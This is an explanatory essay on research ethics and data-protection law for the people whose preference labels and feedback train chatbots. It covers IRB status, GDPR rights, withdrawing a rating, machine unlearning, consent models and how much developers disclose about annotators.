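Sources disagree about who decides that a study is exempt. HHS's *Exempt Research Determination* states that the regulations don't specify who decides and don't require anyone besides the researcher to be involved, whereas Shmueli and colleagues write that only an IRB can decide. HHS recommends that researchers not decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest, but it would accept a system in which a researcher files a yes-or-no checklist and starts work at once, as long as the results are accurate. This guidance cites the section numbers used before the 2018 revision. In practice, researchers have to follow their own university's policy. Arizona's, for example, leaves the decision to a designated IRB member.

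The rule, still in force in June 2026 (eCFR, *Protection of Human Subjects*), may soon change. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter piece strongly opposed to the plan, reported in September that HHS had listed a forthcoming rule to redefine undue influence on vulnerable subjects. The change could matter to annotators because the current text lists economically disadvantaged people among those boards should take particular care to protect.

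### Information about a worker, or only from her

*Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) argues that researchers often obtain information from workers that isn't about the workers themselves.

In some studies, the information is plainly about the workers. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to two groups and had them write questions about a passage of text. They paid one group 15 cents per question, while the other could earn an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled an AI model. The researchers then studied how the two payment arrangements affected what the workers wrote. These workers were human subjects, although the ultimate aim was a better dataset.

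In other studies, workers label whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or another part of speech, and researchers use the labels to train a model. The researchers interact with the workers and use what they supply, but the resulting knowledge is about language. Kaushik and colleagues think these workers are best seen as extra members of the research team.

The first argument is that an activity should have the same status whoever performs it. Researchers sometimes do annotation tasks themselves. In one project, crowdworkers highlighted the passages that justified a label, while in an earlier project the researchers did the highlighting. By this argument, the workers and the researchers are either all research subjects or all members of the research team.

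Kaushik and colleagues then argue that researchers who label their own data aren't experimenting on themselves, because they are making a tool for a study that doesn't examine them. They also argue that if interacting with someone and using the information they provide were enough to make that person a subject, then a technician who reads out a blood-pressure measurement would be a subject of the study she works on, which they consider absurd.

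The argument is convincing about what the workers do, but less so about their position. A member of a research team normally knows what the project is for and can object to it. A worker on a code-named project usually can't, even if she does the same work as a researcher. Kaushik and colleagues accept that such workers need protection and think it should come from employment law. But if a worker is part of the team, that also seems a good reason to tell her what the team is doing.

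Ethics boards disagree too. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's board, which says that questions about things, products or policies may not make someone a human subject. Loyola University's guidance says that a study is human subjects research if it interacts with participants, for instance through a survey, and will be published. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) reports that New York University's board exempted the crowdsourcing of language datasets from its oversight, including experiments on how to collect the data. Kaushik and colleagues would call the workers in many such experiments human subjects, though the board may only have meant that the research was low-risk.

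### The case for treating workers as subjects

Shmueli and colleagues would extend the protection to more workers, but they say that a worker's status can be "a gray area", and that some tasks may not need a board's review even though they put workers at risk. Two other papers describe this position less cautiously. Kaushik and colleagues describe them as suggesting that all crowdwork in machine learning is research on human subjects, and *Ethics Whitepaper* (2024) takes them to mean that crowdworkers should count as participants.

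They argue that labels often reveal something about the annotator. Judging whether a post is hate speech can indicate an annotator's politics, and labelling emotions can reveal her mood. Even for a dull task like labelling parts of speech, researchers using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, can see how long each worker took.

Mechanical Turk also gives researchers each worker's ID, which is linked to her name, email address and bank account. Amazon has used the same IDs elsewhere, so searching the web for an ID could turn up the worker's product reviews. Shmueli and colleagues conclude that the ID is identifiable private information. Under the second part of the Common Rule's definition, obtaining such information can be enough to make the worker a human subject. But universities also hold their research assistants' bank details, and nobody thinks this makes the assistants human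 subjects. The argument that labels reveal things about the workers seems stronger, at least when researchers use what the labels reveal.

Shmueli and colleagues also found 703 papers that used crowdworkers among the 6,776 accepted by three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of these, or 2 per cent, mentioned an ethics board's review or exemption, while 122 mentioned pay.

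This suggests that many researchers weren't asking whether their work needed ethics review, though it doesn't show that the other 689 broke the rules. Some may have had a review without mentioning it, and others may not have needed one. Shmueli and colleagues cite teaching material from Carnegie Mellon University that told students "paid labeling does not require IRB approval". But payment makes no difference to whether a study needs approval, since researchers often pay human subjects for their time.

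They also warn that if every crowdworker counted as a human subject, slow ethics boards could put university researchers at a disadvantage to companies, which can hire the same workers without review.

### Parts of speech, then right and wrong

Suppose a university pays a worker to do two tasks. She first labels "lie" as a verb in "Friends shouldn't lie to each other". Then she reads about someone who knows a friend's husband is having an affair and says nothing, and she labels the silence as wrong.

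The first label is from her but isn't about her. The second seems to be about her if the researchers want to learn what people value, but only from her if she is applying the researchers' policy. Kaushik and colleagues don't discuss moral judgments, so this is an inference from their distinction.

One way to test whether research ethics requires an annotator's consent is to imagine a researcher doing her task instead. The researcher could label a verb equally well and apply a policy at least as well. But if the study is meant to find out what a group of people think about honesty, replacing one of them with a researcher changes the evidence. This supports the inference that such a study requires their consent.

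Review boards' guidance only partly supports treating a worker's moral opinion as information about the worker. According to Shmueli and colleagues, the University of Washington says that asking people's opinions usually produces information about them, which would cover a moral opinion. Whittier's guidance might not cover it, because the question is about someone else's silence rather than the worker's thoughts about herself. But opinion polls also ask about policies rather than the people answering, and a pollster who reports what those people think is surely learning something about them.

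Whether an annotator is a research subject depends partly on whether the study relies on her answer being her own view, as well as on whether it aims to learn what people value. Researchers with that aim might ask her what most people in her town would say. She would then be reporting on her neighbours, and her answer would be about her only if the researchers were also studying her beliefs about them.

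When annotators apply a policy they were given, whether the researchers are studying them depends on how the researchers use the labels. Researchers who check the labels against their own only to correct mistakes in the dataset are managing the work. But if they publish a finding that religious workers apply the policy more strictly than others, they have studied the workers, even though they never asked for a moral opinion.

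The status of a label therefore depends on how researchers analyse it, and they have to tell the board their plan. This is difficult if they have only asked "Which answer is better?" without deciding whether the worker is applying a policy or giving her own opinion. It would then be sensible to treat the answer as information about her. The survey exemption might still apply, so the federal rule might not require her consent. The moral case for asking for her consent is stronger, because she may be happy to label verbs but unwilling to have researchers record her views on marriage.

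### How splitting a study avoids review

Researchers can also decide to study the workers after the data already exist. Kaushik and colleagues show how this creates a loophole:

1. A team pays workers to write questions and answers. It uses them to train a model but doesn't study the workers, so it may not need a board's review.
2. The team publishes the dataset and replaces each worker's identity with a code.
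3. Another team downloads the dataset and studies how the workers differ. It has never interacted with them and can't identify them, so it may not need a review either.

If one team had done all of this, the workers would have been human subjects.

Something close to this has happened. Several teams published language datasets with anonymous worker codes. In 2019, Geva, Goldberg and Berant used these datasets to train models that predicted which worker had written an example. They also found models trained on some workers' examples did less well on other workers' examples. The research was useful, and it is hard to see how it harmed anyone.

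The loophole is more worrying when the original task is unpleasant. Kaushik and colleagues describe a project in which workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The project's researchers also classified the types of offensive language people used, so someone could later use the data to study which workers were good at being offensive. Anonymous codes would help protect the workers from exposure, but no board would have checked whether the first team had warned them about the material or told them that others might study their behaviour.

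Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. A person would then be a human subject if a researcher obtains information about her through interaction and "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" it. A team that planned to publish data that others could use to learn about the workers would need approval before collecting it. Later teams could use the anonymous data without a new review, provided they didn't try to identify anyone. This puts the review at the right point, because only the first team can ask the workers for consent.

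It is hard to decide which datasets the amendment would cover. Almost any dataset with worker codes could be used to study the workers, even one that only labels parts of speech. A broad reading would require board review for most crowdsourced datasets, although Kaushik and colleagues don't want boards to treat all crowdwork as research on human subjects. A team could avoid some of this review by removing the codes before publication, but that would prevent useful research on how much individual workers affect a dataset.

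The amendment also wouldn't stop a single team from splitting a study into two applications, one to collect the data and use only what comes from the workers, and another to use anonymous data about them. The amendment wouldn't apply because the team wouldn't release anything. Kaushik and colleagues want boards to consider a series of related studies together in such cases. They admit that this is hard in machine learning, where researchers often think of their questions only after they have the data.

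### What AI papers disclose

Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) did a later and broader count of papers that had collected data from crowdworkers, *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*. They covered two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and AI journals published by Springer, and compared these with Springer's psychology papers and with CHI, a conference on how people use computers. The table shows how many papers mentioned each subject.

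| Venue | Papers | Ethics review | Consent | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 5% | 3% | 10% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 10% | 8% | 24% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–21 | 275 | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 41% | 74% |
| Springer psychology, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 72% | 65% |

The type of work explains part of the gap. Ninety-five per cent of the psychology papers studied how people behave, compared with 15 per cent at NeurIPS and 9 per cent at ICLR. About 70 per cent of the papers at the two AI conferences had workers evaluate something, such as a model's output. Kaushik and colleagues would say many of those papers didn't need a review.

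But even among papers that did study behaviour, 73 per cent of those in psychology mentioned an ethics review, compared with 10 of 22 at NeurIPS and none of nine at ICLR. The AI samples are small, and participants may have consented even if a paper doesn't mention it. Still, readers of most of these AI papers can't tell what the workers had agreed to.

Conference rules seem to increase disclosure when they are specific. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist asking authors for the instructions they gave participants, the estimated hourly wage and total pay, and any risks to participants, with links to IRB approvals where applicable. The share of crowdsourcing papers that disclosed pay rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 54 per cent in 2021. The share that mentioned ethics review hardly changed, from 18 to 19 per cent, perhaps because authors could decide that the question didn't apply to them.

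ICLR's code of ethics, also introduced in 2021, explicitly includes annotators among human subjects. Under it, authors should assess and report whether they need ethical approval. But only one of the 40 crowdsourcing papers that year mentioned a review, and three of 24 did in 2022. When Hawkins and Mittelstadt compared policies in early 2023, CHI and Springer required ethics review for research on human subjects but didn't require authors to disclose pay. Two other large AI conferences, ICML and AAAI, required neither.

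The NeurIPS questions didn't cover what annotators had agreed to, and ICLR's code didn't require authors to report consent. Springer required authors to certify that they followed the Declaration of Helsinki, an ethical code for medical research that includes informed consent. Many more authors disclosed pay once NeurIPS asked about it, so a conference could probably learn a good deal by asking, "What did you tell annotators about how you and others would use their labels?"

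### Annotators outside the rule

Most annotators who train commercial chatbots work for companies that the Common Rule doesn't bind. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found 47 crowdsourcing papers whose authors all worked in industry. One mentioned an ethics review, one mentioned consent and three mentioned pay. These papers cover only projects that companies published, which may not be typical of the companies' ordinary annotation work.

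Kaushik and colleagues would rely on employment and workplace safety laws, which can help an employee whose company underpays her or exposes her to harm. But many annotators are contractors, and *Ethics Whitepaper* says that crowdworkers lack the usual means of redress, such as complaining to a government agency. Such laws also deal mainly with pay and conditions, so they would be of little use to Katya, who most wanted to know whose AI she was training.

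Some annotators have other protection. Their contract may let them refuse certain material, and data-protection law may give them rights over information that identifies them. A company can also set up its own review, as Meta did for its test of heart reactions. An internal board may understand the technology well, but its members may depend on the company for their jobs. A company could reduce this problem by copying the Common Rule's requirement for an outside member. It could also ask annotators for informed consent, whether or not the law treats them as human subjects.

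Working with a university doesn't necessarily mean that an ethics board reviews what annotators are told. A company could collect moral judgments from its annotators, remove their names and pass the data to a university team. The university's board might review how the team handles the data or decide that no review is necessary. Either way, the annotators would already have done the work, so the board would have had no say in what the company told them.

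## What does the law require, and can a contribution be withdrawn?

Data-protection law applies to many companies that research-ethics rules do not cover. In the European Union, the main statute is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever their annotators live, and to many others that serve people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It gives people rights over their personal data, which means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

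A preference label can be personal data. The closest precedent concerns Peter Nowak, who failed an accountancy exam in Ireland and asked to see his marked script. In *Judgment in Case C-434/16 Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. According to Weblaw's summary, opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a person. The court added that the comments also related to the examiner. An annotator who grades a chatbot is in much the same position as that examiner, so her label is probably her personal data if someone can connect it to her.

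This test is broader than the American one for human subjects. A label marking "lie" as a verb relates to the worker under the GDPR if the vendor uses it to check her accuracy or calculate her pay, even though the label isn't about her in Kaushik and colleagues' sense.

Replacing her name with a code doesn't change this for a vendor that keeps the list of names. It may do so for a developer that receives only the codes, because the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that coded data is not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone.

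### Training without consent

A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and consent is only one of six. For instance, it can rely on a contract when it pays an annotator. For training, the most useful basis is usually "legitimate interests", which doesn't require anyone's agreement.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out the test in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. It must need the data for that interest and have no less intrusive way to get the same result. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

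Suppose a user gives a recipe a thumbs-up in a conversation that also covers her friend's husband's affair. Improving a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, but the company hardly needs the part about the affair to learn from the recipe rating. Taking the whole conversation may therefore fail the necessity test.

The balance of interests depends heavily on what the user could reasonably expect. The EDPB suggests considering whether the data would adjust the service only for that user or change it for every customer. It also warns that mentioning a use in a privacy policy doesn't by itself mean users can reasonably expect it. It cites a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice doubted that Meta's wish to improve its products could override users' interests, given the scale of its data processing. A company would seem to have a particularly weak case for training on the rated conversations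 of people who have switched off training, since they have told it what they expect.

If a company relies on consent instead, the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it, although withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful. According to the regulation's preamble, consent shouldn't be relied on where one side clearly has more power. This gives a vendor a legal reason not to rely on consent from an annotator who would lose her job by refusing.

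### What the company must explain, and when it must stop

Whatever the legal basis, a company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may not reuse them in a way incompatible with those purposes. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the new purpose is connected with the old one, how sensitive the data are and how the reuse could affect the person. Reusing labels from one general chatbot to train its successor would probably be compatible, but using them for a system that screens asylum seekers probably wouldn't be, if the labels were still personal data.

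The company must also tell people who it is, why it wants the data, which legal basis it relies on, how long it will keep the data and who will receive it. A vendor's notice may give only categories of recipients, such as "AI developers". But if an annotator covered by the GDPR requests access to her data, she is generally entitled to the recipients' names, as the Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023). She might therefore learn the name of a client that her managers wouldn't disclose, although the vendor could try to withhold it by citing trade secrets.

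When a company relies on legitimate interests to use a person's data, she can object for reasons connected with her own situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh hers. For example, an annotator who fled a war might object to military use of her labels. The EDPB recommends that companies go further and offer an unconditional opt-out before training begins.

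Erasure is a separate right. It applies when, for instance, the company no longer needs the data, an objection succeeds, or someone withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains. The company must pass the request on to anyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Exceptions include research that erasure would seriously impair.

### When a rating reveals a belief

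The GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and to data about health and sex life. To use such data, a company needs explicit consent or must fit another narrow exception. A legitimate interest isn't enough.

Whether a moral judgment falls into this group depends on the question and the annotator's role. If a company asks an annotator which of two replies about abortion follows its policy, her label reveals the policy. If it asks her to use her own values and stores the answer with her worker ID, the label may well reveal a religious or philosophical belief. The opinion that a friend deserves to hear about an affair is probably too narrow to count as such a belief.

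Answers to "Which reply is better?" are harder to classify. One choice might reflect only that a reply was better written, but two hundred choices on abortion, immigration and religion could show someone's politics quite clearly. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data are sensitive if they allow someone to deduce a sensitive fact, such as a person's sexual orientation from a spouse's name. A company that never intends to work out its annotators' politics could therefore still hold sensitive data.

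The conversation attached to a rating often reveals more than the rating does. The chat about the affair, for example, contains information about the husband's sex life, and he has not consented to its use.

### Changes under negotiation

These rules may become looser. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments agreed on a package of amendments (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new article, described in KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. People would keep the right to object. Sensitive data could remain in training material only if it got there incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if it couldn't, keep it out of the system's answers. That exception presumably wouldn't cover a company that deliberately collected annotators' moral views.

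The campaign group noyb argues that the article would in effect assume that an AI company's interests always win. KIberblick disagrees, because the balancing test is part of the legal basis that the article refers to. Without that test, users would depend on the right to object. None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the final talks can't begin before then.

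### California, and two laws on disclosure

California's Consumer Privacy Act doesn't require a legal basis for collecting data. As King and colleagues explain, it gives residents the right to know what data a company has collected about them, correct it, delete it, limit the use of sensitive information, opt out of the sale or sharing of their data, and receive equal treatment if they use these rights. Since 2023 these rights have also covered people who work for the larger businesses subject to the act, including Californian annotators.

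The right to opt out of "sharing" in this law concerns targeted advertising, so users can't use it to stop a company from training its own chatbot on their ratings. They can ask the company to delete their data, but it may keep data for internal uses that users would reasonably expect. The law's list of sensitive information includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions.

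Two other laws require disclosure to the public. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

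| Law | Does it cover preference labels? | Does it cover user feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, if someone can link them to the annotator | Yes, if someone can link it to the user |
| California's privacy act | Yes, for identifiable Californian annotators of covered businesses | Yes, for identifiable Californian users |
| AB 2013 | Yes; the summary must describe the types of labels | Only in general terms, through data sources and whether they include personal information |
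| AI Act summary | Yes, as training data, but the official template has no separate heading for them | Yes, under a general heading for users' interactions |

Neither disclosure law gives contributors any control. A developer can comply without telling annotators that it used their labels or disclosing what they had agreed to. King and colleagues expect AB 2013 to have little effect because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

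### Does platform-work law reach annotators?

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, mentions platforms that hand out small online tasks "such as tagging", though the law is better known for protecting delivery riders. The directive covers businesses that organise paid work through electronic means at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A data vendor that tracks its annotators with software would probably qualify, wherever it is based, if the annotators work in the EU. The directive doesn't protect an annotator working in Kenya, even if she trains a chatbot for Europeans.

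The directive presumes that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls her work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Workers hired through subcontractors must get the same protection. Platforms must also explain their automated monitoring and how it affects pay, tasks and dismissal. An annotator would learn from this why her account was suspended, but not what her labels were for.

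One rule that bears directly on moral judgments bars platforms from using these automated systems to infer a worker's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. A vendor that wanted a politically balanced pool of annotators therefore couldn't use its monitoring software to infer their politics from their past labels. It would have to ask them, and under the GDPR it would normally need their explicit consent.

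Few annotators can use any of this yet. Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) names Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted laws by 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists alongside them. In the other member states, an annotator generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company until her country passes a law to implement it.

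### One withdrawn rating

Suppose a chatbot shows a user two answers about the affair, A and B, and asks which she prefers. She picks A. The company adds her choice to those of 99 other people, for a total of 60 for A and 40 for B. Three months later, she asks the company to delete her choice.

The company can delete the stored record completely if it can find it. Removing the contributor's account details, as Anthropic does with feedback, protects her privacy but may make the record difficult to find if she wants to withdraw it. The GDPR doesn't oblige a company to keep information that identifies people just so that they can use their rights later. A random receipt number known only to the contributor would let her point to the record without giving her name.

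Her choice may also be in training sets that engineers copied for particular projects. A company that logs which records went into which dataset can remove her choice from all its copies, and future training will leave it out. If the company or a research team has published the dataset, strangers may have downloaded it, and nobody can recall those copies.

Deleting the record doesn't change a reward model that has already learned from it. Her choice was one of 60 for one answer, against 40 for the other, which put the gap between the two answers' scores at ln(60/40), or 0.405. Without her choice the gap would be ln(59/40), or 0.389, but the company would have to retrain the model to get that result. It can't just subtract the difference, because in a real reward model her choice also slightly affected the scores of other answers.

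A company can make retraining faster by planning for it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) divided the data into parts, trained a separate model on each and combined their predictions. To remove a record, they only had to retrain the model that had been trained on it. This was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch for a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for pictures of house numbers. But each model learns from less data, which can make it less accurate.

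Even after the chatbot is retrained without her choice, she might see no difference. A chatbot that only maximises its score gives answer A whether the vote was 60 to 40 or 59 to 40. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of 1, the share of A answers would fall from 60 to 59.6 per cent. Removing her choice would have mattered more if the count had been 50 to 49, because it would have produced a tie.

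Retraining a large language model for one person is so expensive that companies don't offer it. Researchers have therefore turned to machine unlearning, in which they try to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The results are discouraging. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained "unlearned" models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost. The models then regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the other lost facts. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models treated with methods meant to preserve their general abilities kept about 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have forgotten. That rose to 83 per cent after the researchers compressed the models, which is routinely done to make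 them cheaper to run.

These experiments tested facts, which researchers can check by asking the chatbot questions. A preference label is harder to test because the chatbot can't recite it. Two training runs on identical data can also differ by chance, and that difference is probably larger than the effect of one vote in a hundred. So a company that claimed to have unlearned her choice would have trouble proving it, and she would have no way to check.

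**Later systems.** Developers train new models on text that older models wrote, or let older models judge the new ones' answers. The new chatbot may then favour answer A even though her record was never in its training data. Filtering out text that looks like advice on affairs might not prevent this. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the same starting model on those numbers, it also came to prefer owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different bases, and nobody has shown that the influence of a single preference label can pass between models this way.

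### How far the right to erasure goes

European law probably doesn't require a company to trace her choice through all of this. The EDPB considers a model anonymous if the chance of extracting personal data from it, or of getting such data in reply to a question, is insignificant. Nobody could extract one anonymous-looking choice from a chatbot, so the chatbot would normally count as anonymous with respect to her vote, and the right to erasure would cover only the stored records. But a model may memorise a name or a workplace from the text of her conversation and repeat it, in which case the company still has personal data to deal with.

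The law thus does much more to protect her from being identified than to remove her influence on the chatbot. A contributor who withdraws because she fears exposure may get most of what she wants, but she gets very little if her reason is that she now thinks answer A is bad advice.

Regulators can do more if the company had no right to train on the data. The EDPB notes that they could order the company to erase a dataset or even the model, but if the company has since made the model anonymous, the unlawful training wouldn't normally prevent its use. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms built with it, but King and colleagues found no such order against a large chatbot developer.

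Developers make similar promises. When Anthropic changed its default in August 2025, it told users that switching training off wouldn't affect models it had already trained or training runs already under way. The policy is at least clear, but it contradicts what a third of the participants in Malki and colleagues' study believed about opting out.

The most useful safeguard is a delay before training. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting data and using them. If a company kept each rating out of training for 30 days and told the user so, she could withdraw it during that time, and deleting the record would remove her contribution completely. The company would be training on slightly older data, which would matter more for a chatbot it updates every week than for one it retrains twice a year.

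### Asking once, asking broadly or asking again

Medical researchers faced a similar problem when they began to store blood and tissue for studies that nobody had yet designed. They developed several forms of consent, which differ in how much future research a person agrees to at the start.

With one-time consent for a specific study, a donor agrees to a described use, and researchers need new permission for any other. This gives the donor the clearest choice. An annotator could agree in the same way to help train one named chatbot. But a developer often doesn't know what it will build next year, and by then the annotator may have left the platform and be hard to reach for new permission.

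Broad consent covers a whole field. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited half a million people who agreed to the use of their samples and records for health research in general. Participants can withdraw from contact alone or from all further use, but the project can't remove their data from analyses already done. The GDPR's preamble allows people to consent to areas of scientific research when researchers can't fully specify the purpose in advance, but it makes no similar allowance for developing products.

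Broad consent is easier to defend in medicine because "health research" rules out many uses and committees decide who gets access to the data. Consent to "improving our AI" allows almost any use. The same label could help train a homework tutor, a system for rejecting insurance claims or a military planning system, and usually no outside committee reviews each new use.

Renewable consent lets people decide again as new uses arise. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) describes a version for medical research in which participants use a website to follow studies and change their choices. A developer could easily build this for users with chatbot accounts. But people tire of requests, and a developer that launched forty products a year would soon get either no answer or a careless yes. Renewal also applies only to future uses, so saying no in 2027 doesn't undo the training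 a company did in 2026.

When people's judgments may end up in unforeseen systems, the best arrangement seems to be broad consent with limits, plus a new request whenever the developer wants to cross one. For example, an annotator could agree to let her labels be used in general chatbots but not in military, policing or hiring systems. The developer could then train the next version of the chatbot without asking her again, but would need new permission to train a hiring system and would have to treat silence as a refusal. Someone outside the product team should decide whether a new use crosses a limit, because the team has an interest in deciding that it doesn't.

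This costs more for annotators than for users, because the vendor has to keep a way to reach people it no longer employs. Some would never reply, and the developer could not use their labels for the new system. The developer could pay former annotators for a second use, giving them a reason to keep their addresses up to date.

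## What do developers tell the public about their contributors?

An outsider can't tell from a chatbot's answers whose values it has learned. If it advises a user to tell her friend about an affair, that might reflect the views of a few dozen contractors, a company policy or a flaw in a reward model. To judge which, she would need several facts from the developer:

- Who contributed, including how many people there were and where they lived. "Human feedback" could mean 40 people or 40,000.
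- How the company recruited and paid them. A test of agreement with the staff, like the one for InstructGPT, makes annotators more like the staff, and low pay for each task encourages haste.
- What instructions they followed. An annotator applying company policy may judge a song lyric differently from one giving her own opinion.
- How the company handled disagreement. A 60–40 split and a unanimous vote can produce the same chatbot.
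- What the annotators knew. If they thought they were judging writing style, their choices are poor evidence of their moral views.

### What six families of models disclosed

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families from five companies, ending with GPT-5 and Claude 4. The survey's ten questions include how each developer hired and prepared its annotators, who chose the values the annotators applied, and whether the company filtered the annotators' choices. The table gives the main findings about annotators.

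| Models | Who contributed | Recruitment | Instructions | Weak or tied preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | About 40 people, with their ages, sex and education | Named vendors and a screening test | Full document | Dropped ties |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Country, race, age, sex and education | Named websites; chose the most prolific workers | Excerpts and screenshots | Dropped the weakest |
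| Llama (Meta) | Nothing | Several tests, perhaps only for people who wrote sample answers | Partial description | Taught the reward model wider gaps for stronger preferences |
| Gemini (Google) | General statement about diversity | General statement about good practice | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing | Nothing | Short descriptions of six criteria | Nothing |

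Nearly all the detail in the first three rows comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. In the survey, Chalkidis found no further information about hiring for GPT-4 and its successors, or for Llama 3 and 4. Chalkidis also found no statement of who chose the values that Llama, Gemma and Qwen were supposed to learn. One person reading such long documents may have missed something, but information that a specialist can't find is hardly accessible to the public.

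The survey doesn't ask about pay or about what annotators knew, so it leaves out two of the facts an outsider would need.

Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline besides secrecy. Developers now write more about new abilities, such as reasoning and using tools. They may have nothing new to report about human feedback, or they may have replaced much of it with feedback from AI models. Developers whose methods haven't changed could still say so briefly. The shift to AI feedback can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic and Google both stated in 2026 that they still use human preferences.

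### Anthropic's annotators, then and now

Anthropic's 2022 paper is unusually informative about its annotators. According to Chalkidis, all of them lived in the United States, 68 per cent were white, about 80 per cent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 per cent had an undergraduate or master's degree. The company first hired experienced workers on Mechanical Turk and later added people from Upwork.

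The paper also explains that in the harmlessness task, annotators were told to try to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful of two replies. Anyone who saw their choices without this instruction would wrongly conclude that they approved of harmful replies.

The card for Claude 3, published in 2024, has only a general statement that Anthropic works with "several data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers. The workers choose the answers they prefer, evaluate answers by a broad range of criteria, and test models for weaknesses. Chalkidis found a similar statement in the Claude 4 card, and the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same kinds of work.

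These statements at least acknowledge that people do the work, but they give no information that would help someone judge whether a 2026 model's advice is too American. Someone who suspected this of the 2022 model could point out that its annotators all lived in America.

Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's training summary for GPT-6 Astra are no more specific. Google's report on the first Gemini models stated that all data collection met Google's own best practices, which the company had based on guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. That may well be true, but readers can't check it without knowing what the annotators earned or had to do.

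### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on whether they publish 100 pieces of information. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies and found an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024. Some of this fall probably reflects a harder test, because 55 of the 100 items were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. But companies also cooperated less, with only 30 per cent of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

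Five of the indicators concern contributors. Two of these cover which products supply user data for training and how the company makes users aware of this. The other three are about people who create data for the company. One covers where the data come from, another covers the instructions the workers follow, and the third covers how much they earn, where they live and what protections they have.

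These five are among 12 indicators on how companies acquire data, including by means such as web crawling and licensing text. IBM met all 12, AI21 Labs met 11 and Writer met seven. Google and Meta met four each, Anthropic three, and Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek two each. OpenAI met one, so it met at most one of the five on contributors, even though it prepared its own report. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. The researchers scored older models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so the results mostly predate the training summaries that EU law now requires.

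A company can earn a full score without disclosing much detail. If a contract forbids a company to disclose something, Wan and colleagues generally award the point as long as the company is clear about the contract. A developer could therefore earn the point for annotators' pay by stating that its vendor contract keeps the pay secret. One indicator covers what companies tell users about training, but no equivalent covers what they tell annotators, so a company could meet all five indicators without its annotators knowing which product they were working on.

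Companies also scored 25 per cent on average in the index's "usage data" section, which mostly covers how people use the models, such as in which countries and for what purposes. According to the index, users who want to withdraw a contribution can't tell from the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others whether or how the company removes a person's data from its training material on request.

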